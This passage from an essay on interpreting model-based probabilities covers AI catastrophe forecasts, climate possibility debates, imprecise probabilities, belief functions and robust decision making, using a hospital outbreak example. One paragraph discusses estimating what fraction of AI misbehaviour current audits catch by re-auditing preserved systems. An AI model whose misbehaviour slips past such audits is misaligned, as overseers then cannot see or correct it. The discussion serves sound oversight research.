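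Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also push forecasts up, because the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, while the penalty for giving 1% to something that doesn't happen is small.

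Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay predates the models of Johnston and Gan, write that forecasters have no credible quantitative models. They add that such a model would not be enough, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. The conversion of the 65% supports this point. Readers had to supply the chance that the model was adequate, and the answer depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that speculation will gain authority when it is put into mathematical form, and the history of the 75% is close to that.

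In *What are the odds?*, the philosopher Marco Grossi (2025) raises a related difficulty about models in which a catastrophe has to get past several layers of protection. Grossi argues that any estimate of doom is subject to two kinds of uncertainty besides ordinary risk. *State-space uncertainty* is doubt about whether the list of possible situations is complete, and *option uncertainty* is doubt about what the available choices would lead to. Johnston's model is subject to both. For example, it omits harm from people who use AI for cyber warfare, and no weight on any of its seven parameters could represent that harm. A reader's outside-model probability has to include whatever probability she gives to disasters that nobody has thought of.

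Grossi also argues that someone with no idea how well the layers work should expect a higher risk than first appears, because of how the layers are related. But a model can leave out ways to cope as well as ways to fail, as the two versions of Carlsmith's chain did, so an estimate is not necessarily too low just because its model is incomplete.

Regulation is part of the case for building explicit models anyway. Jackson and colleagues report that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify what those are. Without models, companies mostly test whether an AI system *can* do something dangerous, which doesn't show how likely the harm is or whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop dealt mainly with the deliberate misuse of AI, want models that connect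 each capability to the harm it could cause, so that new evidence can update a specific part of the estimate.

They accept many of the difficulties. Records of past incidents are incomplete and give conflicting accounts of the damage, which makes it hard to test a model against them. As criminal use of AI becomes routine, it will also become harder to know how much harm would have happened without it. But they argue that building a model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because the builders have to state their assumptions and can see where evidence is missing.

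The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the probabilities to justify public policy, since a government owes an explanation to the people its rules burden, but they do not object to such forecasts in research or private decisions. An individual can therefore still form a credence for her own use, and a government can still use a model for something other than its percentage. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a minister should not use the failure of 65% of simulated worlds to justify restricting the release of AI models, but could reasonably pay for a measurement that the simulation showed to be important.

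Johnston's work led to a good example of such a measurement. Johnston's result depends heavily on what fraction of misbehaviour today's audits catch, which nobody knows. EleutherAI proposes that companies preserve their current AI systems, along with samples of their work, and audit them again with each new generation of tools. Suppose an audit now finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of tasks, and later audits of the same system find 3.8%, 4.6%, 4.9% and 5.0%. The figures are levelling off near 5%, which suggests that the first audit caught about half. If they instead kept climbing past 20%, today's audits would be catching less than an eighth of the misbehaviour, far below the 30% at the bottom of Johnston's range. An observed catch rate would then replace the guessed one, though perhaps only after several generations of AI.

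## Other ways to report what the runs show

Until someone measures today's catch rate, Johnston's 65% depends on guesses that few readers will share. A modeller can still report some of what the runs behind it show without giving a probability.

### What could happen

On the most modest reading, each run describes an outcome that current knowledge doesn't rule out. In the outbreak model, the city could have anything from 1,200 to 181,000 cases on day 50, so a surge is possible but not certain. This conclusion is the same whether the modeller spreads the draws evenly over growth rates or over doubling times, although that choice changed the share of runs with a surge from 58% to 31%.

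"Rule out" is harder to define. The philosopher Gregor Betz discusses how to justify such forecasts in *What's the worst case?* (2010). He counts an outcome as possible if it is consistent with everything we know. If the city has only 150,000 inhabitants, a run that ends with 181,000 cases fails this test. Strictly, every run fails it, because no epidemic grows at a constant rate for fifty days. Betz answers that an outcome still counts as possible if some story consistent with what we know would also lead to it, but somebody has to argue for this in each case. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), he calls a possibility *verified* once someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know, and warns that a model of a complex system may not be good enough to verify any possibilities.

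In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav considers Betz's test too demanding, since nobody can check a climate forecast against everything we know. The opposite standard admits any outcome that nobody has recognised as excluded, which is too lax because it admits more outcomes when we know less. Katzav proposes that an outcome is possible if we don't know it to be false and if something like the system's actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, very simple models predicted that carbon dioxide emissions would delay the next ice age by various lengths of time. No research feasible then could have refuted these predictions, but Katzav would not have acted on them until more realistic models also produced a delay.

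Katzav, Thompson and colleagues argue in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* that a forecaster should go further and publish a probability distribution only with support from either repeated tests against new data or extremely well confirmed theory. Weather forecasts have the first, and forecasts of planetary orbits may have the second, but climate projections have neither. Their second-best option is a distribution from experts who represent the full range of opinion, published with a warning that it is unreliable to an unknown degree.

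Simple models have suggested that Antarctica might add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. Katzav and colleagues would say it is unclear whether to take this possibility seriously, and they would not give it a low probability. A low probability suits a supervolcanic eruption this century, because we know from the record that such eruptions are rare. There is no such record for the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs.

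Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that treating model results only as possibilities would undermine successful science. Studies of past warming use climate models to estimate the pattern of warming each cause would produce, so if those patterns are merely possible, so is the conclusion that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming. A list of possibilities can also miss extremes, since a small set of models may not produce any.

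Katzav replies that the problem is that nobody can tell what a model's successes imply for its untested predictions, not that the model simplifies. Nobody can tell because the model is itself the main tool for finding out. In climate models from about 2010, the Atlantic's overturning circulation collapsed this century only if researchers added about ten times as much fresh water as had probably caused past collapses. The models' good match to twentieth-century temperatures did not show how much this fault distorted their forecasts. Katzav's argument is convincing for an event no model has ever correctly predicted, but less so for studies of past warming, whose methods researchers have tested on data with known answers.

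Some researchers grade possibilities from 0 to 1. Unlike probabilities, these grades aren't added together. The grade of "A or B" is the higher of the two separate grades, so an outcome is no more possible when a hundred models produce it than when one does. Le Cozannet and colleagues graded sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions this way in 2017. The IPCC had put the probability of a rise between 0.52 and 0.98 metres at 66% or more, so Le Cozannet's team gave that range a grade of 1 and everything outside it at most 0.34. Katzav objects that this brings back the IPCC's probabilities under another name, and that nobody planning sea defences could treat a rise with a 34% chance as less than fully possible.

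Telling the hospital manager only that a surge is possible is of little use. She knew that before anyone ran the model, and it would be true whether the right credence was 2% or 90%.

### A range of probabilities

The manager can keep more of the information by running the model under every input distribution she finds acceptable and reporting the lowest and highest shares. Philosophers call this range an *imprecise probability*. Uniform distributions over growth rate, its logarithm and doubling time gave shares of 58%, 44% and 31%, so she might report 31% to 58%.

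The full range is wider, because these are only the distributions somebody happened to try. The bell curve based on twenty other cities gave 65%. Stopping the range of growth rates at 0.12 and spreading the draws evenly over doubling times gives 22%. If she accepts every distribution between 0.05 and 0.15, the result is 0% to 100%, since all the weight could lie below 0.0921 or all of it above. To get a narrower range, she has to exclude some distributions, and she needs a reason for each exclusion.

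All these runs also assume unchecked exponential growth. If she puts the chance of effective restrictions between 10% and 50%, the range of 22% to 65% becomes 11% to 59%. Katzav and colleagues make a similar point about sets of climate distributions. If the available models don't cover everything compatible with our knowledge, the range of their results doesn't either.

A *probability box* records such a range for a whole distribution at once. For each value of a quantity, it gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the quantity is no higher than that value. A box drawn around the three even spreads contains these bounds:

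| Growth rate no higher than | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 20% | 43% |
| 0.0921 | 42% | 69% |
| 0.12 | 70% | 88% |

The middle row gives the probability of no surge, so the probability of a surge is again between 31% and 58%. In 2007, Hall and colleagues drew an envelope of this kind around published distributions for climate sensitivity, as Katzav and colleagues describe.

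A box loses information because it also includes every other distribution that fits between its bounds. Under the three even spreads, the probability that the growth rate lies between 0.07 and 0.12 ranges from 45% to 50%, but the box allows anything from 27% to 68%.

Boxes are most useful when nobody knows how the inputs depend on one another. If two pumps each fail once in 100 missions and engineers don't know how the failures are related, they can say only that the chance of losing both is between zero and 1 in 100. That range is imprecise, but it doesn't rely on an unchecked assumption that the failures are independent.

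### Belief and plausibility

*Belief functions* let a modeller give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing that weight among them. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) covers them together with probability boxes. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends belief functions for discussions of AI catastrophe.

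Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but the markings on the other three sides are merely unknown to you. *Belief* measures the evidence for an outcome. Only one side certainly has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the evidence against the outcome. Two sides certainly have no star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 is due to ignorance, which you could remove by looking at the hidden sides.

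To get a single probability, you have to make an assumption about the hidden sides. Lohn assumes they resemble the ones you have seen, which gives 1/3. Assuming instead that each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank gives 5/12.

The same idea applies to the outbreak model. Suppose an epidemiologist gives 40% weight to evidence that the growth rate is between 0.10 and 0.15, gives 30% to evidence that it is between 0.05 and 0.09, and assigns the other 30% to ignorance. Every rate in the first interval leads to a surge and none in the second does, so Belief in a surge is 40%, and its Plausibility, which also counts the 30% assigned to ignorance, is 70%. To report a single share of runs instead, the modeller would have to spread that last 30% over the whole range. Spreading it evenly over growth rates puts the share of runs with a surge at 57%, while spreading it evenly over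 doubling times puts it at 49%.

On AI risk, Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers could show what experts disagree about. In one study Lohn considers, one group put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and another put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could have the same Belief (strength of evidence for catastrophe) of 0.05%. The sceptics would then put the evidence against catastrophe at almost 50%, and the concerned group would put it at only 0.15%, with ignorance making up the rest in each case. Lohn notes that the groups' stated reasons suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody had asked the questions that would settle this.

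The questions are worth asking even if nobody does the arithmetic. Combining the same experts' numbers can give very different results. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident in catastrophe and the other 20%. The result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule used to combine their judgments. *Yager's rule* treats conflict between experts as ignorance, while *Dempster's rule* removes the conflict and scales up what is left.

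| What the experts meant by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

In the first row, the experts put no weight against catastrophe, so their evidence doesn't conflict and combines to give 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the next two rows, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and agree against it with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule divides 0.03 by the total weight of agreement, 0.71, while Yager's rule leaves it at 0.03.

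Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful if they have read the same papers. Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has flu and gives measles 1%, while another is 99% sure of malaria and also gives measles 1%. Measles is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule makes it certain. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes and warns that when experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility aren't always bounds on the probability. Reading them as a range of credences may therefore be a mistake.

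### Where a plan fails

A modeller can also look for the conditions that lead to an event without estimating how likely it is. *Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, takes this approach. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts start with a plan and run the model on many combinations of inputs. They search the runs for regions of the inputs where the plan fails, a step known as *scenario discovery*. Then they change the plan and try again.

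Suppose the manager plans to keep the overflow ward closed. In a new version of the outbreak model, restrictions stop all growth on some day between day 20 and day 50. The plan fails if cases exceed 10,000, which happens when the growth rate multiplied by the day of the restrictions is more than ln(100), or about 4.6. With draws spread evenly over both inputs, it fails in 22% of runs. A search might find these two regions:

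| Region | Runs in the region that fail | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 0.10, restrictions after day 35 | 79% | 91% |
| Growth above 0.116, restrictions after day 40 | 100% | 52% |

The first region contains nearly all the failures but also some successes. The second contains about half the failures and no successes. Either region is more useful to the manager than the 22%, because she can find out how fast cases are growing and ask the mayor when restrictions would begin.

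The method still depends partly on input distributions. The 79%, 91% and 52% would change if the modeller spread the draws differently. But every run in the second region would still fail, because that follows from the model's equations alone.

Johnston's runs contain such a region too. With safety effort left as it is, every draw with leakage above 0.22 fails, and these draws account for about 28% of the failures. A reader who rejects the 18% weight Johnston gave these draws can still use the finding to identify a level of leakage above which current efforts would not be enough, but she can't use it to judge how likely leakage that high is.

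Having found where a plan fails, the manager can look for a better one. For $100,000, she could prepare the ward and decide on day 20 whether to open it for the usual $1 million. In the basic model, a surge is coming exactly when the count on day 20 is above 631. Her expected gains, if the probability of a surge is at either end of the range from 31% to 58%, are:

| Plan | At 31% | At 58% |
|---|---|---|
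| Open the ward now | −$380,000 | $160,000 |
| Keep it closed | $0 | $0 |
| Prepare, then decide on day 20 | $210,000 | $480,000 |

Preparing is the best plan for any probability of a surge between 10% and 90%, so she doesn't need to agree with anyone about the input distribution.

### Deciding without a single probability

A choice implies limits on a probability, not an exact number. This is a reply to critics who may object that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. If the manager opens the ward now when her only alternative is to keep it closed, she acts as though a surge has at least a 50% chance. Preparing the ward is consistent with any credence from 10% to 90%.

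The objection has more force when someone makes several choices. Suppose a bookmaker offers the manager a 40-cent ticket that pays a dollar if there is a surge, and then a 50-cent ticket that pays a dollar if there isn't. With a range of 31% to 58%, the first ticket might be worth only 31 cents and the second only 42. If she judges each by its worst case, she refuses both, though together they would cost 90 cents and certainly pay a dollar. She can avoid this by applying the rule to both tickets at once, but only if she knows the second offer is coming.

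People can also rely on probabilities without noticing. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the advice to choose a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures, which often accompanies robust decision making. They ask whether this advice seems sensible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities. Counting futures does rely on them, because the result depends on how the futures are spaced. Opening the ward now is the better of the two original plans in 58% of futures spaced evenly by growth rate, but in only 31% of those spaced evenly by doubling time. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should accept a good enough plan instead of looking for the best one. Neither problem arises when one plan is best across the whole range, as preparing is here.

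Often no such plan exists, and a wide range then gives no clear guidance. If the manager can't prepare the ward, she has to choose between opening it now and keeping it closed, and the range from 31% to 58% includes probabilities that favour each. Several rules exist for this situation:

- The worst-case rule compares the lowest expected gains, −$380,000 and $0, and keeps the ward closed.
- The regret rule compares how much each plan could lose relative to the other. Opening could lose $380,000 and staying closed could lose $160,000, so it also keeps the ward closed.
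- The Hurwicz rule, which Betz describes for best and worst cases, takes a weighted average of the two. It opens the ward only if the manager gives the best case more than about 70% of the weight.
- A more permissive rule allows any plan that is best for at least one probability in the range. Here it allows both.

The manager still has to choose a rule, and the evidence doesn't determine which one. The worst-case rule also makes her decision sensitive to distributions that hardly anyone believes. If she had been willing to open the ward and a colleague then proposed an input distribution that gives 5%, she would have to keep it closed under that rule.

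Bradley, Helgeson and Hill suggest limiting this by using the wider range only when the stakes are high. *Environmental decision-making under uncertainty* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2022) adapts this approach to decisions with several models and applies it to the price of hurricane insurance. The manager would still have to judge how much confidence each range deserves, which may be as hard as choosing an input distribution.

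None of these rules corrects an error that all the runs share. If the growth rate falls steadily, as in the earlier example, the manager who prepared the ward would see about 870 cases on day 20, open the ward because that is above 631, and lose $1.1 million when the surge doesn't come.
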